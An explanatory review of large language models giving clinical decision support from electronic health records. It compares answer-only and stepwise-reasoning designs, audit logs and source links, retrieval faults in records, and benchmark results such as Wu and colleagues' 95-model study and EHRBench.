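# Language models that advise clinicians from patient records: direct answers, stepwise reasoning and safety

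## What the two designs are

Some clinical software passes a patient's electronic health record to a large language model to get a diagnosis, a treatment recommendation or an estimate of risk. In a single-shot design, the clinician gets only the model's answer. In a stepwise design, the clinician also gets intermediate steps to inspect, either before the answer or with it.

An electronic health record (the record) is the digital file of a patient's notes, test results, medicines, orders and diagnoses. Many people add to it over many years, often in free text. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes that text as often lengthy, fragmented and noisy. Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice for a decision. An example is a pop-up warning that two medicines interact.

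A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, estimates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. In a clinical system, the prompt contains an instruction (such as "recommend an antibiotic") and material from the patient's record. Sha, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A roadmap for medical large language models* that this mechanism produces fluent text but does not inherently guarantee that the text is factually consistent or logically valid. This applies to explanations as much as to recommendations, because the model produces both in the same way.

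### Two formulas and several names

Write M for the model. The single-shot design is then

answer = M(instruction, record)

and the stepwise design is

(reasoning, answer) = M(instruction, record).

Wu and colleagues compared two prompts of almost exactly this form. Both contained the same task and clinical text, but one told the model to return only the final answer, while the other briefly told it to work step by step first. The researchers scored only the final answer in both cases.

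*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes both designs in terms of probabilities, with x for the input and y for the answer. A model that answers directly samples y from p(y | x). A model that reasons in writing, called chain of thought, samples a first step z₁ given x, then a second step z₂ given x and z₁, and so on. It samples the answer last, from p(y | x, z₁ … zₙ). Each step becomes part of the input for the steps and answer that follow, so a false statement in an early step can carry through to the answer.

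The order of the reasoning and the answer matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried a variant in which the model gave its answer first and its reasoning afterwards. On school-level maths problems, it did about as well as with no reasoning. A clinician could easily mistake such an output for stepwise work, even though the model wrote all the displayed steps after the answer.

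Researchers have several names for the single-shot design. Wei and colleagues called it standard prompting. Yao and colleagues called it input-output prompting, and *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (Besta, Memedi and colleagues, 2024) uses the same term for a final reply given with no intermediate steps. Wu and colleagues called it "zero-shot", which is a little confusing because the phrase usually means that the prompt contains no worked examples. An input-output prompt can contain worked examples, and Yao and colleagues included five in their prompt for an arithmetic game.

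In the simplest stepwise design, the model writes out its reasoning. In other designs, it acts as an agent that requests test results one at a time, or it makes typed decisions by choosing among fixed options and assigning a probability to each.

### An invented case

In this invented example, a 71-year-old woman has a urinary tract infection and takes lisinopril for her blood pressure. Her doctor is considering trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic also known as co-trimoxazole, and asks the system about it. Her record contains a high potassium result from August 2025 (5.9 mmol/L) and a normal, current one from October 2026 (4.3 mmol/L).

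Trimethoprim reduces the amount of potassium the kidney excretes, as Gbinigie (2018) explains in *Trimethoprim is associated with a greater risk of acute kidney injury*. Lisinopril is a renin-angiotensin system blocker, a type of drug that can also raise potassium. In *Trimethoprim use for urinary tract infection and risk of adverse outcomes*, Crellin, Mansfield and colleagues (2018) describe high potassium as a well-reported effect of trimethoprim, particularly in patients taking these blockers.

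A single-shot system returns this:

> Avoid trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Choose another antibiotic.

A stepwise system returns this:

> The patient takes lisinopril, which can raise potassium. Trimethoprim reduces potassium excretion and can raise it further. The patient's potassium is already high, at 5.9 mmol/L, and the combination could raise it to a dangerous level. The patient should receive an antibiotic other than trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole.

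Both systems have made the same mistake and give the same advice. The first output gives the doctor no premise to compare with the record, and it would read the same if the reason were a sulfa allergy, poor kidney function or an interaction with another medicine. She could work through the question herself and notice that the current potassium is normal, but she would still not know that the system had used an old value. With the second output, she can find the mistake by comparing the potassium of 5.9 in line 3 with the latest result, which is 4.3.

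The doctor still has to decide what to prescribe. The US drug label, as reproduced by DrugCentral, warns that even recommended doses may cause high potassium in patients who take other drugs that raise it, and it calls for close monitoring. She might reasonably choose another antibiotic anyway, or prescribe this one and repeat the blood test. But she can no longer rely on the system's stated reason and has to weigh the risk for a patient whose potassium is normal.

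The stepwise output helped because it stated the number and the doctor looked it up. Line 3 has no date. A doctor who trusted it without checking would end up with both the wrong advice and a false belief about her patient.

### Three things called auditable

People call a clinical system auditable when it writes out its reasoning, keeps a log, or links its statements to sources. Each of these lets a reviewer check different things.

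A reviewer can check each statement in the model's written reasoning against the record and medical knowledge, and can check whether the conclusion follows. In the potassium case, a reviewer can find the false premise this way but can't establish that it led to the answer, because written reasoning may not reflect what the model relied on.

The software around the model logs actions and decisions as they happen: the entries it fetched from the record, the version of the model, the recommendation, and the order the clinician then placed. If the patient comes to harm and the hospital investigates, the log can show whether the October potassium result reached the model. If it did not, the fault lies in how the software searched the record. If it did, the correct number was in the prompt and the model wrote down the other one. These faults need different repairs, but the four lines of written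 reasoning would read the same in both cases. The log does not show why the model used one number rather than the other.

A source link points from a statement in the output to the record entry or guideline that supports it. *Large Language Model Architectures in Health Care* (2025), a scoping review, separates systems that add citations and references from those in which the model explains itself. With a link on line 3, the doctor would open the potassium result and see its date, which is probably the fastest way to catch this mistake. But the link would be valid, since the patient did once have a potassium of 5.9, and it would not lead to the newer result. A reviewer who confirms only that the entry exists and contains that number will pass it.

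MYCIN had something close to all three in one mechanism. A group at Stanford built it in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind severe infections and recommend antibiotics, and it ran on several hundred if-then rules from experts. Under one rule, if an organism is gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. When MYCIN asked the physician a question, she could type WHY, and the program printed the rule it was trying to apply, separating the conditions it had already established from the one still open. She could type HOW to see where an earlier conclusion came from. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter by Scott, Clancey and colleagues revised from a 1977 paper, reproduces a sample session in which one HOW brings up a numbered rule and its weight. Another refers the physician to her own answer to question 11, which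 amounts to a source link. Both commands drew on a "history tree", a log of each goal, the rules MYCIN tried for it, and why any rule failed.

MYCIN reached its conclusions by applying rules, so it could explain a conclusion by printing the rules it had used. A language model has no such rules to print, so its designers have to supply the reasoning, the log and the links separately.

In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a 1984 retrospective, the MYCIN group admitted that the program could not explain why a rule's conclusion follows from its conditions, because it lacked the underlying knowledge. This was a serious gap for students, who did not already know the rules. Language models, by contrast, readily produce this medical rationale, but nobody can assume that it is the one that led to the answer.

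### What the model computes and what the clinician sees

Reasoning models blur the line between the two designs because they are trained to generate reasoning before they answer, whether or not the user sees it. *Medical reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes how one such model, DeepSeek R1, writes out a chain of thought and then gives its response. A company that builds a product on a reasoning model can display all of that text, a summary of it, or none.

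Besta and colleagues divide the path from question to reply into stages. Software may first add to the user's prompt, for instance with standing instructions or retrieved documents. The model then generates its output, which software may process before the user receives anything. This processing can make the text on the clinician's screen quite different from the text the model produced.

In the potassium case, a reasoning model might write all four lines, including the error, and the hospital's software might then show the doctor only the last sentence. She would have a single-shot tool even though the model had worked in steps. If the software shows a summary instead, she can catch the error only if the summary keeps line 3. "The patient takes lisinopril, which interacts with this antibiotic" would be a fair summary, but it leaves that line out. The software could also keep the full reasoning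 in a log that an investigator might read months later but the doctor could never see.

Older methods had this property too. In self-consistency, a technique that Yao and colleagues describe, the model writes many separate chains of reasoning for one question and the system returns the most frequent answer. The user sees one answer that no single chain accounts for.

Wu and colleagues gave both of their prompts to 95 models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. An instruction to return only the answer does not by itself stop a reasoning model from reasoning first, so the label on that condition describes what the researchers requested, not necessarily what the model did. The steps a model computes may improve its answer even if the software hides them, but a clinician's ability to catch an error depends on what the software displays.

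### The case for steps and the case for short answers

MYCIN's explanations grew partly out of a debugging tool. Edward Shortliffe, who wrote the program, had added a command that displayed the current rule in Lisp code. The group then realised that an English version would give physicians some justification for the program's questions. The group's retrospective lists understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion as reasons for a system to explain itself. It adds that physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do with advice, so they must understand the basis for it.

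Wei and colleagues made a similar claim for language models, calling written reasoning "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model". They added that nobody could yet fully characterise the computation behind an answer.

Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, applied the idea to medicine. They wrote prompts that told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now several generations old, to reason as doctors learn to, for example by listing candidate diagnoses or updating a probability with each finding. On free-response versions of US licensing exam questions, GPT-4 got between 72% and 78% right with every stepwise prompt, and none of the doctor-like prompts differed significantly from an ordinary step-by-step one. Savage and colleagues put more weight on what a reader could learn from the reasoning.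 In a sample of 100 GPT-4 rationales, 65% of those for wrong answers contained a false logical statement, compared with 18% of those for right answers.

A visible flaw in the reasoning is a useful but rough warning sign that the answer is wrong. If the same rates held for a model that is right 78% of the time, an answer with flawed reasoning would be right about half the time, and an answer with no visible flaw about 89% of the time. About a third of the wrong answers would have no visible flaw in their reasoning. The test used exam questions rather than real records, and the paper acknowledges that GPT-4 might have been explaining its diagnoses after the fact, in whatever format the prompt requested.

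Designers who favour stepwise reasoning claim that it will help clinicians catch errors that a bare answer would hide, and that trainees will learn from it. They also claim that it will give investigators something to examine after a patient comes to harm, and make the clinician who signs the order better able to answer for that decision. *Critique of impure reason* (2025), a review of how medical language models reason, noted a surprising lack of studies on the subject, so these claims have less evidence behind them than their familiarity might suggest.

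The first argument for short answers is that they save time. A model generates text piece by piece, so reasoning delays the answer even when the software hides it, and displayed reasoning also takes time to read. A busy doctor may skip the reasoning, and then it offers no protection. It is more worrying if she reads it and finds it convincing. Wu and colleagues warn that a plausible explanation can encourage too much trust when it doesn't reflect how the model actually reached its decision.

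The MYCIN group counted persuasion as a benefit, which was easier to defend when the persuasive text was the rule the program had run. A language model can write an equally persuasive paragraph for a wrong answer. The four lines about potassium might prompt one doctor to check the lab results but convince another that she doesn't need to.

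## How a patient's record reaches the model

Other software assembles a clinical model's prompt from parts of the patient's record, so some mistakes happen before the model starts reasoning. In the potassium case, the mistake may have begun when a search returned the August result but missed the October one.

### From the hospital's database to the prompt

A patient's record holds structured fields and free text. A structured field has a fixed meaning, such as the name of a lab test, its value, its unit or the time the sample was taken. Free text includes progress notes, letters, radiology reports and discharge summaries.

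Software can fetch structured fields through a standard interface such as FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which delivers data in typed units, such as an "Observation" for a blood result, a "Condition" for a diagnosis and a "MedicationRequest" for a prescription. Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, propose a system that takes in patient data this way. They note that vendors implement FHIR differently, hospitals customise it, and some fields arrive incomplete. Software must also translate between vocabularies, such as ICD-10 for diagnoses and RxNorm for medicines, which can slightly change the meaning.

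Notes need more work because software has to find the facts and interpret the abbreviations. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. *A Large Language Model Based Pipeline for Review of Systems Entity Recognition* (2025) points out that if the software only extracts items that appear in the note, a reviewer can check each one against the original wording. A summary or an inference is harder to check because it may not match any particular phrase.

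The next step is to choose which parts of the record to include, because a long history can exceed the model's maximum input length. Many systems use retrieval, which means they split the text into passages, score each one for relevance to the question, and put the highest-scoring ones into the prompt. Some score passages by the words they share with the question. Others compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, so that "short of breath" can match "dyspnoea".

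A language model can also make the selection. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had a model choose sections of clinical guidelines based on short summaries. It found the right section more often than word matching or embeddings did, and it returned fewer sections. This advantage may not extend to patients' notes, which usually lack the headings and editors that guidelines have.

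The designer also decides how many passages to include. Five might be enough for a question about one blood test but far too few for a question about ten years of diabetes. *heiDS at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (2025), an entry in a competition on answering patients' questions from excerpts of their notes, replaced a fixed number with one that depends on the question. The order of the passages also matters, because chronological order makes a trend easy to follow, whereas sorting by relevance can separate a result from the later note that corrects it.

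Fitting text into the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will use it well. In *EHRBench*, Xie, Han and colleagues (2026) increased the number of background events in their test questions from two to six. The accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small model, fell from 40.5% to 37.9%, while that of the larger Qwen3-32B barely changed (46.9% to 46.7%). Six events is far less text than a real record, so this experiment can't show how either model would handle hundreds of pages.

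### Faults in the record

Clinicians often begin today's note by copying yesterday's. Suppose a doctor stops a patient's warfarin, a blood thinner, on Tuesday, but the words "on warfarin" stay in the notes until Friday. A search then finds several recent notes that list the drug, and the model writes, "The patient takes warfarin (Friday's note)." The note is dated correctly, but its information about warfarin has been out of date since Tuesday. Showing this step could even reassure a doctor who would otherwise have checked the medication orders.

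An old lab value is easier to catch if the step gives the date of the sample, which the potassium output left out.

Medication lists are a different problem because a record can hold several: the family doctor's prescriptions, the patient's own account on admission, the hospital's orders and the pharmacy's dispensing history. If the model uses one list without mentioning that another disagrees about a beta blocker, its reasoning will still look coherent, and the doctor may not know to ask the patient. Ordinary code can compare the lists beforehand and put any disagreement into the prompt, which seems safer than relying on the model to mention it.

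Units can reverse the meaning of a result. A blood glucose of 18 mmol/L (about 324 mg/dL) is high, while 18 mg/dL is dangerously low. If the unit is lost during extraction, the model might recommend sugar for a patient who needs insulin. The doctor has a good chance of noticing the error if the model's reasoning includes the step "glucose is critically low at 18", especially if she has just seen the patient. A bare recommendation to give glucose provides less information for her to check.

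Missing results are the hardest fault to detect, because the model can't describe an entry it never received. A result may be missing because nobody ordered the test, the lab hasn't finished it, another hospital has the result, or the search failed to retrieve it, and the prompt looks the same in all four cases. A doctor might notice that the model's reasoning never mentions kidney function, for example, but only if she expected it to.

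The surrounding software has a log of what it searched for and what came back. It could use this log to display "creatinine: latest result 3 October; troponin: none found" beside the recommendation, which would be just as useful in a single-shot system.

### How a source link works

Alu and Oluwadare set out a full design for source links and illustrate it with a patient who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It works as follows:

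1. The hospital stores guidelines, drug-interaction data and research papers in a library. Each item carries its authors, date, source type and a grade for the strength of its evidence. The system logs every update, so an auditor can later establish what the library contained on a given day.
2. A doctor asks how much fluid to give. The software takes the patient's blood pressure from the record, converts "low blood pressure" to the standard term "hypotension", and searches the library by more than one method. It discards passages that score below a threshold.
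3. The model writes a recommendation from the remaining passages and attaches a source identifier to each claim. In the example, it recommends 30 mL of intravenous fluid per kilogram and links to the 2021 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guideline.
4. A second AI component, the "critic", checks that the cited text supports the recommendation before the doctor receives it.
5. The system logs the time, the user, the question, the sources, the passages behind each claim and the output. It logs the patient's data only as a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint.

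The hash in the log protects privacy. An investigator can use it to confirm that the system used a particular blood pressure, but can't read the blood pressure from it, so the hospital must also keep the original data.

These links lead to medical literature, so they can show where "30 mL per kilogram" came from but not whether the patient's blood pressure was current. The published example wrongly labels the fluid advice a strong recommendation; the 2021 guideline downgraded it to a weak one. The link goes to the right document, so a doctor who opened it could find the mistake.

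Alu and Oluwadare did not build the system, so they have not measured how often its links would be right or how often the critic would detect a wrong one. They propose to test it first on medical question sets and written cases, then with 50 to 60 clinicians, who would work without AI, with an ordinary citation tool and with the new design.

Links can also lead into the patient's own record. *LCDS* (2025) describes a system that drafts discharge summaries and links each sentence to the record. The software gives every sentence in the record an identifier, and GPT-4o then returns the identifiers of those that support each draft sentence. When a user clicks on a draft sentence, the interface highlights the supporting sentences.

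GPT-4o adds the links after the draft is written, so a reader who follows them to check a summary may not find the sentences that the model used. Other systems instruct the model to cite retrieved passages as it writes, or ask it to name sources without retrieving anything.

### Whether the source supports the claim

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, explains that researchers measure separately whether a source supports a statement and whether a citation points to the correct source. Zhang and colleagues tested how often a real quotation fails to support the claim it is attached to. They had 14 models answer 222 synthetic questions based on four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, and required a word-for-word quotation for every clinical claim.

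Ordinary code checked that each quotation appeared in the cited section. Another language model then judged whether the quotations supported every detail of the claim. Its input was only the question, the claim and the quotations, much the same information a busy doctor would have without opening the guideline.

Claude Opus 5 supplied a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. Some small models failed to quote the source accurately. For example, only 69.0% of the quotations from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the source, even after allowing for differences in formatting.

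Most of Opus 5's shortfall came from quotations that supported only part of its advice. For example, a model might recommend starting a statin and repeating the cholesterol test in three months, but quote only the sentence about the statin, even though the guideline may well support the repeat test too. When the researchers searched the same sections for better quotations, Opus 5's fully supported share rose to 85.1%. Much of its problem was therefore poor choice of quotations, which is less alarming than invented advice but still leaves the doctor unable to verify the answer from the screen.

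A designer could run such a search automatically before displaying the answer. This would improve the link to the guideline, but it wouldn't show that the guideline applies to this patient, because the test used no patient records.

### False details planted in clinical text

A claim can have a working link and a supporting quotation and still be false because the record is wrong. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond to false information in a case. According to Respan, a software vendor, the study used 300 vignettes, each with one fabricated lab result, physical sign or medical condition, and tested six models.

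Omar and colleagues counted a response as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the fabricated detail. The hallucination rate ranged from 50% to 82% across models and prompting methods. A prompt designed to reduce hallucinations lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o performed best, and its rate fell from 53% to 23%. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the output is, made no significant difference.

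These models are now old, but newer ones may also be affected. Respan reports a rate of 65% for GPT-5 in a 2026 follow-up, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. That figure is second-hand, and GPT-5 is also more than a year old.

Omar and a partly different group later used real hospital notes in a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* (2026). They inserted one fabricated recommendation into each discharge summary, according to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026). One was that a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk. The wider test also included invented cases and social media posts, and covered 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reported that the models accepted errors more often in discharge notes than in social media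 conversations.

The professional tone that makes a clinical note credible also seems to make its errors more persuasive to the model, which is a problem for any system that takes its facts from the record. Showing the model's reasoning steps helps if the doctor recognises an erroneous detail as impossible. It helps much less if the detail is plausible, such as another patient's blood result filed in the chart by mistake, because the step would match the record exactly and a link to its source would lead to the misfiled entry.

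The researchers planted these errors, so the percentages don't show how often working systems repeat false information. They also don't measure harm. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) object in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* that such rates count every unsupported statement equally, though an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol could lead a clinician to act very differently.

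### What record-based tests leave out

Real records are also difficult to test models on because the notes often contain the answer. If a discharge summary begins with "Diagnosis: pneumonia", a model can score well on a diagnosis question just by reading it. A doctor who needs help with a diagnosis has no such summary yet. The accuracy score won't reveal this leak, but the model's written reasoning can if it mentions the summary.

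Xie and colleagues built EHRBench partly to avoid this. They left out notes and used coded diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions from hospital stays in three American datasets. They kept only stays with at least five diagnoses and three treatments.

A medical language model looked for relationships between coded events, such as high blood sugar and treatment with insulin. Software then searched a database of relationships extracted from medical abstracts and kept a candidate only if it found supporting evidence and no contradiction. It also removed wrong options that might have been defensible answers. Of 465,748 candidate relationships, 62,786 became templates for questions.

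Each template could produce up to 16 items through changes in wording, answer order and format, which brought the total to 960,067. The benchmark therefore contains fewer separate clinical problems than items.

A diagnosis question asks which other condition the patient probably has during the same stay, a treatment question asks what treatment the patient probably received, and a prognosis question asks which diagnosis may appear at the next stay. To avoid giving away the answer, the two background events in each question can't repeat or paraphrase either side of the relationship it tests.

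GPT-5.2 scored highest of 31 models, with 70.9% on multiple-choice questions. The models averaged 69.3% accuracy on treatment, 55.0% on diagnosis and 46.7% on prognosis. Simple matching of words and meanings does not explain the scores. The best program that relied on such matching answered 32.8% of the six-option questions correctly, while GPT-5.2 answered 66.8% correctly.

The standard EHRBench question contains only three events from the patient's stay. It has no notes to search, no conflicting medication lists and no lab values with missing units. A model could do well on EHRBench and still fail on a real record because the software gave it the wrong potassium result.

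Another limit is that the answer key counts what clinicians coded or prescribed as correct if the literature search could support it, even though that isn't always the best decision for the patient. The researchers also reviewed 225 relationships that the filter had rejected and judged about 24% of them clinically plausible. Unusual but correct decisions are probably among the most likely to be rejected.

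Xie and colleagues also varied how much reasoning some models did before answering. GPT-5-mini improved from 66.0% at the lowest setting to 69.9% at the highest, but used about three times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). The smaller GPT-5-nano reached 66.3% at medium effort but fell to 61.2% at high effort. In about 10% of cases at high effort, it reached its length limit before giving a final answer.

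## Whether writing out the reasoning makes the answer more accurate

The effect of written reasoning on the accuracy of medical answers seems to depend on the task. Wu and colleagues found that most models did worse on clinical text when they reasoned in writing first, although doing so makes language models much better at maths problems. In studies of harder questions, such as what is wrong with a patient in an emergency department, models that reason tend to do better.

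### Ninety-five models on 87 clinical tasks

Wu and colleagues took their tasks from BRIDGE, a benchmark of clinical text in nine languages. The text came from health records, case reports and online consultations. The model had to give a diagnosis or a diagnosis code in some tasks, and pull out drug names, answer a question or write a summary in others.

Each model did the tasks with both the answer-only prompt and the stepwise one, and the researchers subtracted one score from the other:

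ΔScore = S_cot − S_zs

S_cot is the score with written reasoning (chain of thought), and S_zs is the answer-only (zero-shot) score. They also expressed the difference as a percentage of the answer-only score:

ΔScore (%) = 100 × (S_cot − S_zs) / S_zs

GPT-4o, for example, averaged 44.2 out of 100 with the answer-only prompt and 40.7 with written reasoning, a relative drop of 8.0%.

Written reasoning lowered the scores of 82 of the 95 models (86.3%), although the two scores for one of these, Meditron-7B, both round to 9.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest answer-only score, lost 1.6 points, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1. Ten of the 13 models that improved gained less than one point. The researchers also tried four other pairs of prompts on four models, and written reasoning lowered the scores every time.

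Weaker models lost a larger share of their scores. The fifth of models with the highest answer-only scores lost 5.8% on average, and the lowest fifth lost 9.9%. Wu and colleagues infer that reliable reasoning requires a more capable model. But the pattern holds only in percentages. In points, the full results give an average loss of about 2.4 for the top fifth and a little under 2 for the bottom fifth, whose answer-only scores were much lower.

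### What went wrong in the reasoning

To see whether length mattered, the researchers sorted the outputs of four models into ten groups by how many words of reasoning they contained, then compared the two prompts on the same items within each group. GPT-4o's loss grew from roughly 5% in the groups with the shortest reasoning to 15% in those with the longest. For MeLLaMA-70B, a medical model, it grew from about 5% to 22%.

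Harder cases tend to produce longer reasoning, which could explain part of this. But the answer-only scores on the same items fell much less, so difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate over a long chain of reasoning, but they did not test this by making the models reason more briefly.

They also measured how closely the reasoning kept to the medical concepts in the input. Software extracted the set of concepts in the clinical text (C_x) and the set in the reasoning (C_r), and compared them in two ways:

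overlap = |C_r ∩ C_x| / |C_r ∪ C_x|

coverage = |C_r ∩ C_x| / |C_x|

Suppose a note mentions lisinopril, high blood pressure, a urinary infection and potassium, and the reasoning mentions lisinopril, potassium and kidney failure. They share two of the five concepts, so the overlap is 0.4. The reasoning includes two of the note's four concepts, so the coverage is 0.5. Scores rose as overlap and coverage rose, and the loss from written reasoning shrank.

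This supports the idea that models do better when they stick to the record, but the measure doesn't account for values or dates. Reasoning that named the right drug and blood test would count as well grounded even if it used last year's potassium result.

Language models seem to have particular trouble with numbers. Numeric values, units and abbreviations for tests, such as "plt" for platelet count, appeared disproportionately often in the reasoning behind wrong answers. Names of diseases and treatments were more common in the reasoning behind right ones.

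The researchers had OpenAI's o3 check the reasoning of four models for three types of error. The models had to predict death in one set of hospital records and diagnose patients in two others. A hallucination is a claim that the input or medical knowledge doesn't support. An omission leaves out a fact that the answer needs. Incomplete reasoning breaks off or fails to justify its conclusion.

The o3 judge found hallucinations in 7.7% of GPT-4o's outputs and 25.4% of Llama-3.3-70B's. Omissions were much rarer, at 1.7% and 3.0%. MeLLaMA-70B did far worse, with omissions in 87.8% of its outputs and incomplete reasoning in 96.8%. A clinical expert who reviewed a sample of 200 agreed with at least 97% of the errors o3 flagged for each type. This shows that few of o3's flags were wrong, but it doesn't measure how many errors o3 missed. The expert also found cases in which a model treated an old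 condition as current, similar to the mistake in the potassium example.

### What the average hides

Many of the 87 tasks require little reasoning. If a note gives the name and dose of a drug, the model only has to copy them, and writing a paragraph of analysis first could lead it to depart from the note. The published averages combine all the tasks, so they can't show whether the loss of accuracy came mainly from extraction and coding or affected diagnosis just as much.

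The scoring may also exaggerate the harm. For summaries and answers to questions, Wu and colleagues used ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. "Acute renal failure" and "his kidneys suddenly stopped working" mean much the same thing but share no words. A model that rewords its answer after a long analysis could therefore score lower without making a medical mistake.

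Some models may also have scored lower because of how they formatted their answers. The researchers limited their concept analysis to models that gave a valid response more than 90% of the time with written reasoning, which implies that others fell short of that rate. An answer that software can't find is a fault in a clinical product, but not an error of medical judgement.

The prompts were deliberately generic and contained no worked examples. The researchers also didn't try retrieval or a vote among several chains of reasoning, either of which might have helped.

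Reasoning models complicate the comparison further, because they can reason under either prompt. The results for Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, help to separate the two effects because users can turn its built-in reasoning on or off. These are the average scores of four Qwen3 models in the tests by Wu and colleagues:

| Model | Built-in reasoning off, answer-only prompt | Built-in reasoning off, stepwise prompt | Built-in reasoning on, answer-only prompt | Built-in reasoning on, stepwise prompt |
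|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |

When the prompt asked only for an answer, built-in reasoning raised the scores of all eight Qwen3 models tested with and without it by 1.7 to 6.1 points. Adding a request for written reasoning then lowered the scores of seven of them. These models did best when they reasoned first and then gave a short answer, so the conclusion that reasoning hurts on clinical text is too broad.

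That is an awkward result for anyone who wants a system that clinicians can inspect, unless the software also displays the built-in reasoning.

For extraction and coding, an answer with a source link seems the better choice. A doctor can compare a drug name with the highlighted sentence in a few seconds, and an explanation adds little to that check. If writing out the reasoning lowers accuracy even slightly, the explanation would have to help her catch many more errors to make up for it. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time with bare answers and 87% with written reasoning, and she catches a fifth of the errors in the bare answers. She would miss eight errors in every 100 bare answers. To miss no more than eight with written reasoning, she would have to catch five of the 13 errors, or 38%.

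### Training a model to reason about records

Training a model on patient records might help it reason better about them. In *EHR-R1*, Liao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on MIMIC-IV, a research dataset of real hospital stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Their training data had 300,000 examples with written reasoning and several million without.

No clinician had written down this reasoning, so the researchers generated it. Software looked for items in the record that were statistically related to the recorded answer and linked them using a medical knowledge base. GPT-4o then turned the links into written steps. Medical experts rated 100 of the results for how well the steps supported the answer, and the average score was above 4 out of 5. The method teaches a model to justify what the hospital did, which may not have been the best decision.

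The main test, EHR-Bench, is different from EHRBench by Xie and colleagues. In 24 of EHR-Bench's tasks, the model reads a patient's record up to a certain moment and predicts what comes next, such as tests, diagnoses or treatments. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of the model's suggestions that were correct with the share of the correct items that it found.

EHR-R1-72B, the largest of the trained models, scored 0.6744, compared with 0.3535 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.3155 for GPT-4o. Most of this lead says little about reasoning, because EHR-R1 had trained on the same tasks with records from the same hospital and the other models had not. A smaller experiment compared direct answers with reasoning in the same model:

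| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, before training on records | 0.1624 | 0.1456 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training on records | 0.2425 | 0.2286 |
| EHR-R1-1.7B | 0.5300 | 0.5438 |
| EHR-R1-72B | 0.6281 | 0.6418 |

Writing out the reasoning lowered the scores of the untrained models and raised those of the trained ones by about 0.014. Liao and colleagues report a larger benefit for the 72B model, from 0.6039 to 0.6418, but the lower score comes from a version that was not trained on the reasoning examples. Training on those examples raised the model's score to 0.6281 even when it answered directly. A designer could therefore train a model on the examples, have it answer directly in daily use, and keep nearly two-thirds of the gain.

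Built-in reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score by about six points in the tests by Wu and colleagues but lowered it slightly here, possibly because general medical reasoning doesn't help much in predicting what one hospital did next. It may help more when the options are fixed. GPT-5-mini gained almost four points from longer reasoning on the multiple-choice questions that Xie and colleagues built from coded records.

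### Risk prediction

A hospital may not need a language model to estimate a patient's risk of death or readmission. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with conventional machine learning on both predictions, and later added models from early 2025. It measured performance with AUROC, which for predictions of death is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

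On structured data from MIMIC-IV, AdaCare, a specialised neural network trained on the full dataset, scored 94.3% at predicting deaths in hospital. It has about 200,000 parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. GPT-4o scored 86.0% with no training on the task, and DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 84.0%.

When the conventional models were trained on only ten patients, the best of them scored 80.0% and fell behind GPT-4o. A language model could therefore be useful for a rare or new disease, when a hospital has few past cases.

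Newer language models also did better on clinical notes. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.6% when predicting deaths, while GatorTron, an older type of language model trained for the task, scored 91.5%. But Gemma-3-4B, a small general model, scored 96.6%, which suggests that the outcome was fairly plain from the notes.

DeepSeek built its reasoning model, R1, and its ordinary model, V3, from the same base model, so comparing them is a rough test of whether reasoning helps. The two were almost equally accurate in predicting deaths from notes. For readmissions, V3 scored much higher than R1 on notes (87.3% to 58.2%), but R1 scored higher on structured data with the more detailed prompt (73.9% to 62.7%). The prompt for the notes encouraged all the language models to write out their reasoning, so neither model was restricted to a bare answer there.

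Another comparison seems to give reasoning models a large advantage. *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding* (Naliyatthaliyazchayil, Muthyala and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five chatbots could rate patients' readmission risk as low, medium or high from sections of 300 real discharge summaries. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3, were right for 72.6% and 70.6% of patients, while the three models without built-in reasoning were right for between 33% and 41.3%.

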